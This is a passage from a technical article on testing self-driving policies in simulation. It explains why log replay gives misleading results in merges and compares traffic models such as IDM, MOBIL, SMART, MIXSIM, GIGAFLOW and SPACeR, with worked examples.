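| What car B does | Policy enters 10 m ahead | Policy enters 13 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Holds 25 m/s, as in the log | Collision at 2.8 s, closing at 2.2 m/s | No collision, smallest gap 0.5 m |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² after 1 s | No collision, smallest gap 2.8 m | No collision, smallest gap 5.8 m |
| Accelerates at 1 m/s² after 1 s | Collision at 2.4 s, closing at 4 m/s | Collision at 3.1 s, closing at 4 m/s |

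Replay shows neither the likely outcome nor the worst one. Most drivers would probably slow down at least a little, which is enough if they react quickly. In the 10-metre merge, B avoids the collision by braking at 0.45 m/s² if the driver reacts in one second, but has to brake at 1.25 m/s² if the reaction takes two seconds and at 4 m/s² if it takes two and a half. Whether the merge ends in a crash therefore depends mostly on how attentive and patient B's driver is, and the log contains no information about how that driver treats people who cut in.

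The 13-metre merge is more worrying for a tester because the replay shows no collision, even though the merge ends in a crash if B accelerates. The time to collision in the replay never drops below one second, so the merge would also satisfy nuPlan's limit of 0.95 seconds.

Even when B brakes and there is no collision, the 10-metre merge is poor driving because it leaves two cars less than 3 metres apart at about 22 m/s. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) examines this kind of behaviour in simulation. A planner that optimises only its own reward merges with a small gap and makes the modelled human brake. As the planner gives more weight to the inconvenience it causes, it leaves a larger gap, until the human can keep the same speed throughout. Replay cannot show testers where a policy lies on this scale, because a replayed car never brakes in response to the ego vehicle.

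### When the recorded driver made room

Replay can also make the policy look better than it is. Suppose in another log, the human on the slip road and car B are both driving at 25 m/s, with B 10 metres behind. The human indicates, and B's driver slows at 1 m/s² for four seconds. This widens the gap by 8 metres to 18 metres, and the human merges into it.

The policy under test drives the same path at the same speed but never indicates. In the replay, B still slows down as it did in the log, and the policy merges without trouble. On the road, B's driver would have had much less reason to slow down. If B had kept its speed, the policy would have merged 10 metres ahead of it at 25 m/s, a gap of 0.4 seconds. The replay result is a false pass because B's driver was making room for the original driver, who had indicated.

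Checking for drift would not catch this error, because the ego vehicle is exactly where the human was at every moment. The policy's behaviour differs from the human's only in its use of the indicator, which a planner in nuPlan cannot control because it returns only a path.

Before a merge, other drivers respond to how a car moves as well as to its signals. Goto and Eder (2023), in *Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?*, studied how people in the main lane of congested traffic judge a merging car by what it does beforehand. Their findings suggest that the car is more likely to succeed if it positions itself to make its intention clear, and that slowing down cooperatively during the preparation could increase trust. What a test measures therefore depends on when the policy takes over from the human. If it takes over after the human has indicated and B has slowed, the gap is real,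 but the test only covers whether the policy can use a gap and not whether it could have obtained one.

Research on robots in crowds has dealt with this problem for longer than research on cars has. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) tested a planner that expects people and robots to make room for each other. The first test used a video recording of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten runs, the planner received the start and destination of a real pedestrian who had walked through the crowd. Its paths averaged 370 pixels long, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that predicts each person's movement separately.

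These favourable results came from a recording of a crowd making way for a person. In Trautman's words, "the person created space", and the test was whether the planner would anticipate that space. It could not show whether people would make the same space for a robot. Trautman wrote that true validation required live interaction, and later did 488 runs with robots in a university dining hall at lunchtime. There, the planner that predicted each person's movement separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the most developed cooperative planner. These runs confirmed the favourable result, which the recording alone could not do.

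### Fixing the other driver's choice

A merge can be reduced to two choices. The policy goes or waits, and B goes or yields.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy goes** | Collision or near miss | Policy merges ahead of B |
| **Policy waits** | Policy merges behind B | Both hesitate and lose time |

A log fixes what B does, whatever the policy chooses. If B held 25 m/s in the log, the policy can only do well by waiting, but if B made room, it can go without risk. A replay score therefore measures whether the policy's choice suited what B did in that log.

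On the road, the policy's choice also influences B's. B may yield if the car shows early and clearly that it is coming, but may keep going if the car hesitates. To judge whether the policy chose well, a tester has to know how likely B was to yield in response to each choice, which requires both columns.

Too much waiting, the bottom right cell of the table, can also be a strategic failure. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Many researchers attributed this to the planner being too uncertain about where people will walk, so they tried to solve it by better predicting each person's movement.

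Trautman's thesis shows that better predictions are not enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. Suppose the planner knows exactly where every pedestrian will walk, whatever the robot does. It scores each path by its length plus penalties for collisions, and lower scores are better. Each additional pedestrian occupies more of the floor, and the robot cannot make anyone move aside, so the lowest available score can only stay the same or rise. In a dense enough crowd, the robot will freeze even though its predictions are perfect. People get through such crowds because they adjust to one another as they walk.

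In the imagined world of this proof, everyone's path is fixed in advance, as it is in a log replay. A planner that treats people as obstacles on fixed paths is correct in a replay, even though it is wrong about real crowds. Stopping or taking a long detour may be the best decision available to it there. A planner that expects people to make room will be wrong whenever the recorded crowd doesn't happen to open up. Choosing between the two planners by replay therefore favours the fixed-path assumption, which causes freezing.

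Trautman rejects the opposite assumption, that everyone will give way to the robot, because it would make the robot overaggressive and potentially dangerous. His planner starts by assuming cooperation but gives more weight to observations as the robot gets closer to people. If someone keeps walking straight ahead, the robot eventually goes around them.

Stopping can also change how people behave. A Caltech news article about Trautman's work reports that passers-by generally ignored a robot that moved with purpose. Once it paused, some people began to harass it, a crowd might gather, and the robot could not get going again. In a replay, nobody reacts to the stationary robot, so a pause delays it by only a few seconds. Drivers may treat a hesitant car somewhat differently, but some will pull around it or block it in, and a replay would not show that either.

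### Replay does catch some reckless merges

The replay of the 10-metre merge did end in a collision, which would have warned the tester. Replays produce many such warnings. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,636 nuPlan scenarios in which the ego vehicle departs from the log and other road users would have to react. When they replayed the recorded traffic, the ego vehicle collided with another road user in 83 per cent of the scenarios.

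That figure comes from Zhang and colleagues' search for paths that would cause conflict, so it is not a collision rate for ordinary driving. They also required that the other road users could avoid the conflict by behaving reasonably. The replay collisions therefore show that another road user would have had to respond. They don't show whether the policy required too much, such as an emergency stop, or only the routine adjustments drivers make for each other.

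A benchmark may also discard the warning. If the policy in the 10-metre merge has finished changing lanes when B hits it from behind, nuPlan's fault rule does not count the collision against the policy, just as it does not count rear-end collisions that are harmless artefacts of replay.

A tester can still use these collisions to decide which episodes to examine more closely, but those episodes would not include the 13-metre merge or the merge without an indicator.

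### Many logs contain many responses

Each log records one response, but a company with a large fleet has millions of logs. These logs show some drivers braking for a merging car, some holding their speed and some accelerating, so the logs together contain a great deal of information about how people respond.

To use responses from other logs, however, the tester has to decide which ones apply to this merge, because the roads, speeds, gaps and drivers differ. Working out what B would have done here means estimating the response function, and that estimate is a traffic model. In *MIXSIM*, Suo and colleagues trained such a model on recorded scenarios and used it to make the other road users react in simulation. They could then test questions such as what would happen if the self-driving vehicle changed lanes.

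The estimate can also be badly wrong, even with plenty of data, because human drivers choose when to merge. Sadigh describes how a driver who wants to change lanes nudges towards the next lane to find out whether the other driver is aggressive or accommodating. Suppose half of all drivers would make room, and people complete a merge only in front of those drivers. Every completed merge in the logs then shows a driver who gave way. A model fitted to these merges would predict that everyone gives way, and a policy that merges without testing the other driver first would meet resistance half the time. The logs also contain abandoned attempts, but a model can learn from them only if it detects small movements towards the line and what followed them.

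Zhang and colleagues found that traffic models that fit the logs well do not necessarily react well. They trained six models on about 640,000 scenarios. One, SMART, reproduced recorded traffic very closely. When it controlled every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, its simulated cars caused 0.013 collisions with the ego vehicle per scenario. When the ego vehicle instead followed an independent path that departed from the log, the figure rose to 0.142. Some of the rise is unsurprising because Zhang and colleagues chose those paths to provoke conflict. Comparing two other models avoids this problem because both were tested on the same paths. MTR's simulated cars strayed further from their recorded positions than CTG's did, yet they caused 0.15 collisions per scenario, compared with 0.62 for CTG.

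All six models did better than replay, which scored 0.98 on the same measure. Large collections of logs are therefore very useful for studying responses, but only when used to build a model, which must itself be tested.

### Short tests end before the response matters

If drivers need about a second to react, a replay should be reasonably accurate for about a second after the policy departs from the log. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) studies models that predict what the car's front camera would have recorded if the car had braked or accelerated differently. It uses this reasoning to argue that fixed traffic is suitable for questions about roughly the first second after the change.

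The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't help with strategic failures. During the first second of the 10-metre merge, B holds 25 m/s in all three versions, and the gap shrinks to 5.5 metres without anything going wrong. A test that stopped there would be accurate, but it would end just as B's driver begins to respond, and that response decides the outcome. A four-second test, like NAVSIM's, would include the outcome, but also three seconds in which a real driver would have been responding. The one-second allowance is also too long if the policy has already behaved differently before the manoeuvre, for example by failing to indicate.

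In a test lasting only a few seconds, a policy can also score well by cautiously continuing what the human driver was doing. *Driving on Memory* (2026) found that in NAVSIM, the ego vehicle's recorded motion at the start shows whether critical actions such as braking have already begun. Good scores for avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights therefore do not necessarily show that the policy identified the road users or signals in front of it, let alone that it can negotiate with other drivers.

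*Driving on Memory* recommends closed-loop tests over longer routes, though its results on another benchmark show that length alone is not enough. It also recommends adding road users that were not in the log and that force the policy to interact.

### Traffic that never gives way as a safety margin

One might still defend replay as a cautious test. Replayed cars do not slow down or make room for the car the policy is driving, so a policy that is safe among them should be even safer among human drivers, who do.

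This argument wrongly assumes that replayed cars never give way. They repeat whatever their drivers did in the recording, and in many recordings the drivers gave way to the human. In those logs, replay is more lenient than the road. A driver can also do worse than hold a steady speed, as in the version of the merge where B accelerates.

Log replay's supposed caution also makes failures hard to interpret. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained a policy by self-play, in which many copies of the policy drive among each other. The policy succeeded less often in log replay than among its own copies. The paper attributes this to merges and yields that assume reciprocity, which may fail when the other cars do not respond. The lower replay score alone cannot show whether the policy relies on more courtesy than human drivers show, which could be a serious fault,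 or whether human drivers are courteous enough and the drop is an artefact of replay.

Trautman and Patel (2020) encountered a similar ambiguity with pedestrians in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*. They removed one person at a time from the Zurich recording and gave a robot planner that person's start and destination, which guaranteed at least one path through the crowd. Two planners had caused no collisions in simulators with responsive pedestrians, but in this test each came within 21 centimetres of somebody in 17 per cent of runs. No two people in the recording had passed that close to each other.

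Trautman and Patel blame the simulators, whose pedestrians yielded too readily. That is plausible, but the recorded pedestrians could not yield at all, so the true figure could well lie between zero and 17 per cent. Trautman and Patel suggest using tests on recorded crowds to invalidate a planner, since such tests can show that it most likely will not work but not that it will.

A planner that drives into someone who had no reason to expect it has failed by any standard. In log replay, however, a planner may come too close to a pedestrian only because the recorded pedestrian did not take the half step that almost anyone would take, and in that case the planner may not have failed. To test a policy against a driver who really never yields, or one who accelerates to close the gap, the tester has to program that behaviour, and the simulation is then no longer a replay.

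## Choosing how simulated road users respond

A reactive simulation needs a response function, which a log does not contain. Nobody knows the true function, so the tester substitutes a formula, a model trained on logs, or a population of simulated drivers who learned to drive among each other. This choice determines what car B does in the 10-metre merge, where the ego vehicle enters at 20 m/s while B approaches at 25 m/s, and can therefore determine whether the policy passes.

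### Car-following by formula

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced the Intelligent Driver Model in 2000, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, to study motorway congestion. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, write it as

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

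s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Three quantities describe the situation: the car's speed v, the gap s to the car ahead, and the closing speed Δv. Six constants describe the driver:

- v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road.
- T is the headway, the time gap the driver likes to keep.
- s₀ is the gap at a standstill.
- a is the maximum acceleration.
- b is the comfortable braking rate.
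- δ, usually 4, sets how quickly acceleration fades as the car nears v₀.

The second line gives the desired gap s*, which grows with the car's speed and grows further if the car is closing in on the one ahead. When the real gap is much larger than s*, the last term of the first line is negligible and the car speeds up towards v₀. When the real gap is smaller than s*, the car brakes, and because the ratio of the two gaps is squared, it brakes very hard if the real gap is much smaller.

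Suppose B's driver has a desired speed of 30 m/s, a headway of 1.5 seconds, a standstill gap of 2 metres, an acceleration of 1 m/s² and a comfortable braking rate of 2 m/s². At the moment the ego vehicle enters the lane,

s* = 2 + 25 × 1.5 + 25 × 5 / (2√2) = 2 + 37.5 + 44.2 = 83.7 m

acceleration = 1 − (25/30)⁴ − (83.7/10)² = 1 − 0.48 − 70.06 ≈ −70 m/s²

This is about seven times the acceleration of gravity. No car can brake that hard, so simulators cap the result, which Kesting and colleagues do at 8 m/s². Changing the constants would not help much, since even a desired headway of half a second gives 34 m/s².

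Kesting and colleagues trace the overreaction to a worst-case assumption. The braking term is meant to prevent a crash even if the driver ahead suddenly brakes to a stop as hard as possible. Human drivers assume, usually correctly, that this won't happen. In one of the paper's simulations, a car merges 10 metres ahead of an IDM car while both are travelling at 80 km/h. The gap isn't shrinking, but the IDM car brakes at the full 8 m/s².

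To correct this, the paper calculates a second value, the braking that would just prevent a collision if the car ahead kept its current acceleration. When this value is mild and IDM's is extreme, the combined model brakes only a little harder than the comfortable rate. In the 10-metre merge, B brakes at 2.9 m/s² instead of 70 m/s². This is much closer to what an alert human driver might do, so this version is a good choice for testers who want to keep a formula for merging tests.

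With the ordinary IDM formula and braking capped at 8 m/s², B brakes immediately because IDM has no reaction time. The speeds match after about half a second, with the cars still 8.6 metres apart. B then keeps braking because IDM's desired gap at that speed is 33 metres. The driver in the previous section, who took a second to react and braked at 2 m/s², came within 2.8 metres. Using IDM therefore produces a comfortable pass in a situation that was a close call with that driver, and a tester will notice the problem only by recording how hard B had to brake.

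Until the ego vehicle enters the lane, B does not respond to it, because the only other vehicle in the IDM formula is the car ahead. Hagedorn and colleagues point out that nuPlan's IDM cars ignore vehicles in adjacent lanes, including those trying to change lanes. A policy that edges towards the line to find out whether B will make room therefore gets no response. Barging in forces B to make an emergency stop, so IDM traffic favours policies that barge in.

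Crashes simulated with traditional traffic models reveal little about real ones. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing explain in *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) that these models assume rational drivers who avoid collisions. Crashes still occur in the simulations for numerical or kinematic reasons, but they "do not have explanatory or predictive power". A model that could predict crashes would have to include the weaknesses of human perception and reaction, and in 2008 there was no general way to do that.

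IDM controls speed but not steering, so the simulator must supply each car's path. nuPlan's cars follow the centre of the lane. In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, cars follow the paths their human drivers took, which preserves natural cornering but can send a car into space that the ego vehicle now occupies. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) examined all 187 collisions of their policy in 44,097 Waymax scenarios and blamed 56 per cent on unavoidable behaviour by IDM cars, such as swerving into the ego vehicle. They were judging their own policy, but published videos of the collisions for others to check.

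Even so, IDM is still a sensible default for tests of following and braking. It needs no training data and hardly any computing, gives the same result every time, and can be understood from two lines of algebra. Testers can also vary the drivers by changing the model's constants. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025) lists the constants that matter in each situation: desired speed on open roads, headway in steady following, standstill gap in creeping traffic, and the two acceleration constants when speeds are changing. For example, Kesting and colleagues represent a lorry with a headway of 2 seconds and half a car's acceleration.

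### Lane changes by rule

MOBIL ("Minimising Overall Braking Induced by Lane changes") is a lane-changing model for simulated cars. It uses a car-following formula such as IDM to calculate how each affected car would accelerate or brake before and after the lane change.

The first check is for safety. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) gives the condition as ãₙ ≥ −b_safe, which means that the driver who would end up behind the car must not have to brake harder than a set limit. If the change is safe, the car makes it when the benefit is large enough. The rule, as *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent* (2024) states it, is

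(ã_c − a_c) + p × [(ãₙ − aₙ) + (ãₒ − aₒ)] > Δa_th

Here a is a car's current acceleration and ã is its acceleration after a lane change. The subscript c marks the car changing lanes, n its new follower and o its old one. The threshold Δa_th prevents lane changes for a trivial gain, and p is the politeness factor.

For example, a car may be stuck behind a slow van while nobody is behind the car. It could accelerate by 0.5 m/s² more in the left lane, but a driver there would have to slow by 0.8 m/s². The car changes lanes if its own gain plus p times the other driver's change exceeds a threshold, here 0.1 m/s². With p = 0, the sum is 0.5, so the car changes lanes. With p = 1, the sum is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so it stays. With p = −0.5, the sum rises to 0.9 because the other driver's inconvenience counts as a benefit, which is one way to simulate an aggressive driver.

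In the merge, MOBIL lets B change lanes instead of braking if the lane on its far side is free. It also allows simulated cars to cut in front of the ego vehicle, which nuPlan's IDM cars cannot do because they stay in the centre of their lanes. But it does not make B respond earlier, because neither formula has a term for a car that is still in the next lane and preparing to merge. Developers can write extra rules for such cases. Hagedorn and colleagues note that rule-based traffic usually includes hand-written rules for priority, traffic lights and courtesy, and that it is hard to extend to new situations because every manoeuvre needs special logic.

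### Predicting the next movement

Other traffic models learn how to respond from logs. Suo and colleagues describe SimNet (2021), an early example, as one-step behaviour cloning, in which a network receives a recorded scene and learns to predict what the driver did next. Every training step starts from a recorded position, but in simulation each step starts from wherever the last prediction left the car, so small errors add up, as they did when PDM-Open veered off the road. Later models differ largely in how they deal with this problem.

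*SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) borrows its method from language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. In *SMART*, the tokens are short movements. It cuts recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and groups similar ones to produce a fixed vocabulary of movements, such as "straight on at this speed" or "slight left while braking". It cuts the road map into pieces of up to 5 metres in the same way.

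A Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then learns to predict each road user's next movement from that road user's earlier movements, the nearby road and other road users within 50 metres. It assigns a probability to every movement in the vocabulary. To prepare the model for its own errors, the developers replaced some of the correct movements in training with similar ones, so that it learned to carry on from slightly wrong positions.

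Hagedorn and colleagues adapted SMART to nuPlan. The adapted model has 7 million parameters, and training it on 150,000 scenarios took four days on one GPU. Every half second during a test, it takes the last second of traffic as input and chooses one of 1,024 movements for each car. This is fast enough for large test runs. Wu and colleagues report between 5 and 20 milliseconds per prediction for their version.

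Unlike an IDM car, B can now respond while the ego vehicle is still moving towards the line, if drivers in the logs did so. But it may respond up to half a second late, because it finishes its current movement before the next prediction. This delay is a minor fault in a model of human drivers, who also need time to react.

A more serious problem is that Hagedorn and colleagues always use the most probable movement, to make the simulation repeatable. Suppose nine in ten drivers would brake for the merging policy and one would accelerate. Even if the model has learned these proportions perfectly, B brakes in every run, so the tester never sees the crash that happens when B accelerates. If movements were drawn at random according to their probabilities, B would sometimes accelerate, but the tester would need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once.

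Models of this kind also choose each road user's next movement separately. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that, given the scene and everything that has happened so far, each road user's next movement is independent of the others'. Two cars can therefore move into the same gap in the same half second, and neither can correct this until the next prediction.

### Traffic out of noise

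Developers build a diffusion model by adding random noise to recorded trajectories and training a network to estimate that noise so that it can be subtracted. To generate traffic, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in steps until plausible trajectories remain.

In its simplest form, this method isn't reactive. The model generates several seconds of traffic at once, so the traffic can't respond to what the ego vehicle does during those seconds. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each car a separate noise level for each moment, low for the past and high for the future. As the simulation advances, the nearest moments become clean and leave the sequence, while new noisy ones join at the far end. The simulator writes the ego vehicle's actual position into this sequence, and the model adjusts the moments that are still noisy to fit. All vehicles update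 ten times a second.

Only some of the cars in nuPlan-R respond to the ego vehicle, however. The simulator ranks them by

score = w_d × exp(−d / d_thresh) + w_v × |v_rel| / max|v_rel| + w_h × (1 − |cos Δθ|)

where d is the distance from the ego vehicle, v_rel the relative velocity and Δθ the difference in heading, while d_thresh and the three weights w are settings. The cars with the highest scores get the diffusion model, and the rest replay the log. Peng and colleagues do this to save computing and to keep most of the traffic close to the recording.

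The ranking can leave out the car that matters most in a merge. Suppose all the weights are 1 and the distance setting is 20 metres. B is 10 metres behind the ego vehicle, travelling 5 m/s faster in the same direction. An oncoming car on the other carriageway is 30 metres away, with a relative velocity of 45 m/s, the highest in the scene.

| | Distance term | Velocity term | Heading term | Score |
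|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car B | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Oncoming car | 0.22 | 1 | 0 | 1.22 |

The oncoming car ranks higher, although a barrier separates it from the ego vehicle. On a busy motorway, enough such cars could push B out of the reactive group, and the tester would then be testing the merge by log replay without realising it. The ranking depends on the weights, so the practical remedy is to save the list of reactive cars with every run. Mixing reactive and replayed cars can also cause replay artefacts indirectly, when a reactive car brakes for the ego vehicle and a replayed car hits the reactive car from behind.

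In nuPlan-R's tests, about 5 per cent of the learned cars left the drivable area, while none of the IDM cars did. Labelling errors probably account for most of these cases, because 4 per cent of the cars in the logs did too.

### Keeping the route and releasing the driver

Testers often want to rerun a particular incident, such as a near miss that a driver reported, with a new policy. SMART and nuPlan-R's agents can start from the same scene, but the car that cut in during the original incident may not cut in again.

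MIXSIM, Waabi's traffic simulator, separates a driver's route from how the driver follows it. It first infers each car's route from the log as a sequence of lane segments. Because recorded positions are noisy and lanes lie close together, it looks for the most probable sequence as a whole rather than matching each position to the nearest lane. A learned policy then drives each car along its route and sets its acceleration and steering at every time step in response to the surrounding simulated traffic.

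Suo and colleagues trained this policy by having it drive whole simulated scenarios and penalizing it for the distance between its cars and the recorded ones. Training therefore included situations caused by the policy's own errors, which SimNet's method does not allow. In their comparison on city streets, this training more than halved how often simulated cars left the road.

In a rerun of the merge, B follows the same route along the motorway but can change speed instead of always holding 25 m/s. The tester can also give a car a different route to see what would have happened if it had turned off the motorway or cut in.

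The route leaves out the driver's temperament. If B's driver was tailgating and flashing headlights in the log, the MIXSIM version of B still stays on the motorway, but it responds to the merge as the learned policy would. The route can also include part of the recorded response that the simulation is meant to replace. Suppose B changed lanes in the log to make room for the human driver on the slip road. That lane change becomes part of B's route, and B may repeat it even if the policy under test waits. Testers should check for lane changes near the ego vehicle before they trust a route.

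### Drivers who learned from each other

Self-play needs no logs of human driving. In GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple, a single neural network drives every road user in 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The road users start in random places with random destinations. They earn rewards for arriving and for staying in their lanes, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh driving. They crash constantly at first, but after about 100 billion steps of experience they merge reliably from several blocked lanes into one.

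The largest training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on eight GPUs. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, that comes to less than $8,000.

GIGAFLOW is useful as simulated traffic mainly because it contains many kinds of driver. During training, each road user gets its own reward weights, so one is strongly discouraged from running red lights and another hardly at all. A few will drive against the traffic. Each road user has access to its own weights but not the others', so it has to learn to drive among road users with unknown weights. After training, a tester can set the weights to place a cautious or an aggressive B behind the same merge. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW with the aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. Its version performed worse than the original, but the paper also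 set out to verify that such weights produce the intended variety.

However, these settings are not calibrated to human drivers. A tester can make B more aggressive, but cannot tell from the setting whether one driver in ten behaves that way or one in ten thousand. Self-play traffic can therefore show that a policy fails against some kind of driver, but not how often the policy would encounter such a driver.

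GIGAFLOW's road users may also have developed habits that people do not share. With all weights set for safety and less random disturbance than in training, they covered more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, but they were driving among copies of themselves that had learned the same ways of handling a merge. A developer who trains a policy by self-play and then tests it in traffic from the same training run measures how well it drives among road users with the same habits. It may do less well among others, like the policy described in the previous section, which relied on reciprocity and did worse in log replay.

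Until recently, most testers could not use this option because rebuilding GIGAFLOW was too expensive. In 2026, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released an open-source version with training code and agents trained entirely on CARLA's artificial maps. Their *Announcing OpenGigaflow* reports that the new version matches GIGAFLOW's benchmark results and needs one GPU for training instead of eight. Those benchmarks measure how well the agents drive as planners, but good planners may not be realistic substitutes for human traffic, which includes people who drive badly.

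### Anchoring self-play to human driving

SPACeR, from the simulation company Applied Intuition and several universities, tries to keep the speed of self-play without its foreign habits. Chang and colleagues start with a model of the SMART type, trained on human logs, and use it as a reference while a much smaller policy learns by self-play. At every step, the small policy receives

reward = task reward + α × log π_ref(action | scene)

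where π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives to the action the small policy chose, and α sets how much this matters. An action that humans rarely take in such a scene costs the policy reward even if it is safe. A second term, with its own weight, penalises the policy for the difference between its whole range of probabilities and the reference model's.

The second term was more useful. Rewarding only probable actions pushes every driver towards the single most typical response, which makes traffic less varied than real traffic. Matching the whole range of responses preserves some of that variety. Without an anchor, the simulated cars strayed an average of 12.7 metres from the recorded paths, even in the closest of several runs, compared with 4.1 metres for SPACeR.

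SPACeR's policy has about 65,000 parameters, roughly a fiftieth as many as the reference model, and takes one to two days to train. It simulates 212 scenarios a second on one GPU, compared with 22 for SMART. This speed makes it attractive for very large test runs, or for repeating each scenario the dozens of times needed to observe rare responses.

The anchor's reliability depends on the logs used to train the reference model. The model was trained on thousands of scenes similar to those in everyday traffic, but on few abrupt merges that human drivers seldom attempt. In such a merge, its probabilities are partly extrapolated, and B's response depends more on the rewards for avoiding a crash.

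SPACeR may also handle traffic lights poorly, because it runs in the simulator GPUDrive, which according to *TerraZero* (2026) does not model signals. Unless a tester adds signals, it would be unwise to use SPACeR traffic to test junctions where the policy depends on other road users stopping at red.

### What simulated drivers notice and remember

A traffic model cannot respond to anything missing from its input. IDM uses the gap to the vehicle ahead and the speeds of both vehicles. SMART, MIXSIM, GIGAFLOW and nuPlan-R's agents use the positions, headings, sizes and movements of the vehicles around them. None of these inputs shows whether a vehicle is indicating. All of these models would therefore respond the same way to the policy that merges without indicating as to one that indicates, so the false pass described in the previous section would still occur in reactive simulation.

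Simulated drivers are similarly limited by how much history they use. IDM uses none, Chang and colleagues give SPACeR's drivers none either, and SMART in nuPlan receives one second. These models treat a driver who has waited twelve seconds behind a hesitant ego vehicle the same as one who has just stopped there, so no simulated driver loses patience. A policy that dithers at junctions can therefore pass the test.

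The old formulas can avoid this problem. In their 2008 paper, Kesting and colleagues let some of a driver's constants change over time to represent frustration in a traffic jam. A tester could do the same at a junction by reducing B's headway and politeness the longer it waits. The tester would have to guess the values, but the test would at least include the response in question.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

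Most of these methods concern cars. Hagedorn and colleagues use SMART only for vehicles. SPACeR replays pedestrians and cyclists from the log in its main experiments, and AETHER also replays pedestrians. Adding learned cars to a simulation therefore does not make pedestrians at a crossing react to the policy being tested.

Replayed pedestrians still cause artefacts in simulations that count as reactive. GIGAFLOW's policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute four of them to pedestrians who walked into the vehicle while it was stopped or taking evasive action. Scripted pedestrians cause the same problem. In CARLA, where a script can send someone into the road as the ego vehicle approaches, a fifth of the policy's recorded infractions came from pedestrians or cyclists who darted out and did not respond to its attempt to avoid them.

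Self-play can include pedestrians. In GIGAFLOW, the shared network can be set to act as different road users, such as a pedestrian, lorry or bicycle. The simulated pedestrians respond, but they learned from general rewards for arriving and not colliding rather than from watching how people cross a road.

In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues used SPACeR to control all road users, with separate outputs for each type. Its pedestrians and cyclists scored 0.73 for realism on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as its vehicles. Removing the penalty that ties the policy to the reference model lowered the pedestrian and cyclist score to 0.61. But the score uses measures designed for vehicles, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not capture whether people keep to the pavement or use crossings. A simulated pedestrian could therefore score well and still be useless for testing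 how a policy behaves at a zebra crossing.

For now, the safest approach at a crossing is to script several pedestrian responses and run the policy against each. When the ego vehicle fails to slow, the pedestrian stops in one script, keeps walking in another, and hesitates and steps back in a third. These tests don't measure how common each response is, but they keep the result from depending on a single recorded walk.

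### Matching the traffic to the test

The simplest traffic model that can produce the response being tested is usually the best choice, because its faults are easier to find. A simulation can also combine models, using a detailed one for the two or three cars around a merge and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) for the rest.

| Purpose of the test | Suitable traffic | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
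| Finding out whether a rear-end collision in replay was an artefact | IDM on recorded paths | Instant reactions and very hard braking |
| Comparing software versions on following and braking | IDM | No response to cars in other lanes |
| Coping with cars that change lanes | IDM with MOBIL | No response before a car enters the lane |
| Merging and negotiating in dense traffic | SMART or nuPlan-R's agents | Rare responses that never appear, and cars that still replay the log |
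| Rerunning a particular recorded incident | MIXSIM | Routes that contain a response to the original driver |
| Facing drivers from timid to aggressive | GIGAFLOW or OpenGigaflow with varied settings | Settings with no known human frequency |
| Repeating many scenarios in human-like traffic | SPACeR | Unusual manoeuvres and traffic lights |
| Hesitating at a junction | IDM with constants that change as drivers wait | Guessed values for impatience |
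| Giving way at a crossing | Several scripted pedestrians | Unknown frequency of each response |

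## Checking that simulated road users react plausibly

A tester who replaces replayed traffic with a traffic model adds a second piece of software to the test, and faults in that model can change the result as much as faults in the policy. *Apollo World* (2026), a technical report from Baidu on a simulator for its robotaxis, describes a test on recorded scenes with dense traffic in which the developers varied one setting, the aggressiveness of the simulated road users. The rate of collisions with the ego vehicle was 2.1 per cent at the most conservative setting, 3.8 per cent at the default and 15.6 per cent at the most aggressive. Anyone who reports one of these rates therefore has to justify the setting used.

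A traffic model can remove collisions seen in log replay without reacting plausibly. Baidu's driving software got through 92.3 per cent of ordinary scenes without a collision in log replay, and 98.9 per cent when the other road users could react. *Apollo World* counts the difference as collisions that the reactive traffic "repaired". This repair rate treats the removal of a replay artefact as a success, but it does the same when the policy drives recklessly and a very accommodating simulated driver avoids the collision.

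Developers can also train simulated road users to avoid collisions better than people do. One of Baidu's training stages, which penalised collisions heavily, cut the collision rate of the simulated traffic from 1.51 to 0.60 per cent, while the average distance from the recorded paths rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.78 metres. A low collision rate is therefore poor evidence that simulated drivers behave like real ones, who are sometimes distracted and crash. The most widely used check instead compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic.

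### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

In 2023, the robotaxi company Waymo launched a public benchmark for traffic models, described in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert et al., 2023). Montali and colleagues explain that replayed road users look far too aggressive, while cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) are too accommodating. They wanted models in between that reproduce the whole range of human behaviour in the right proportions.

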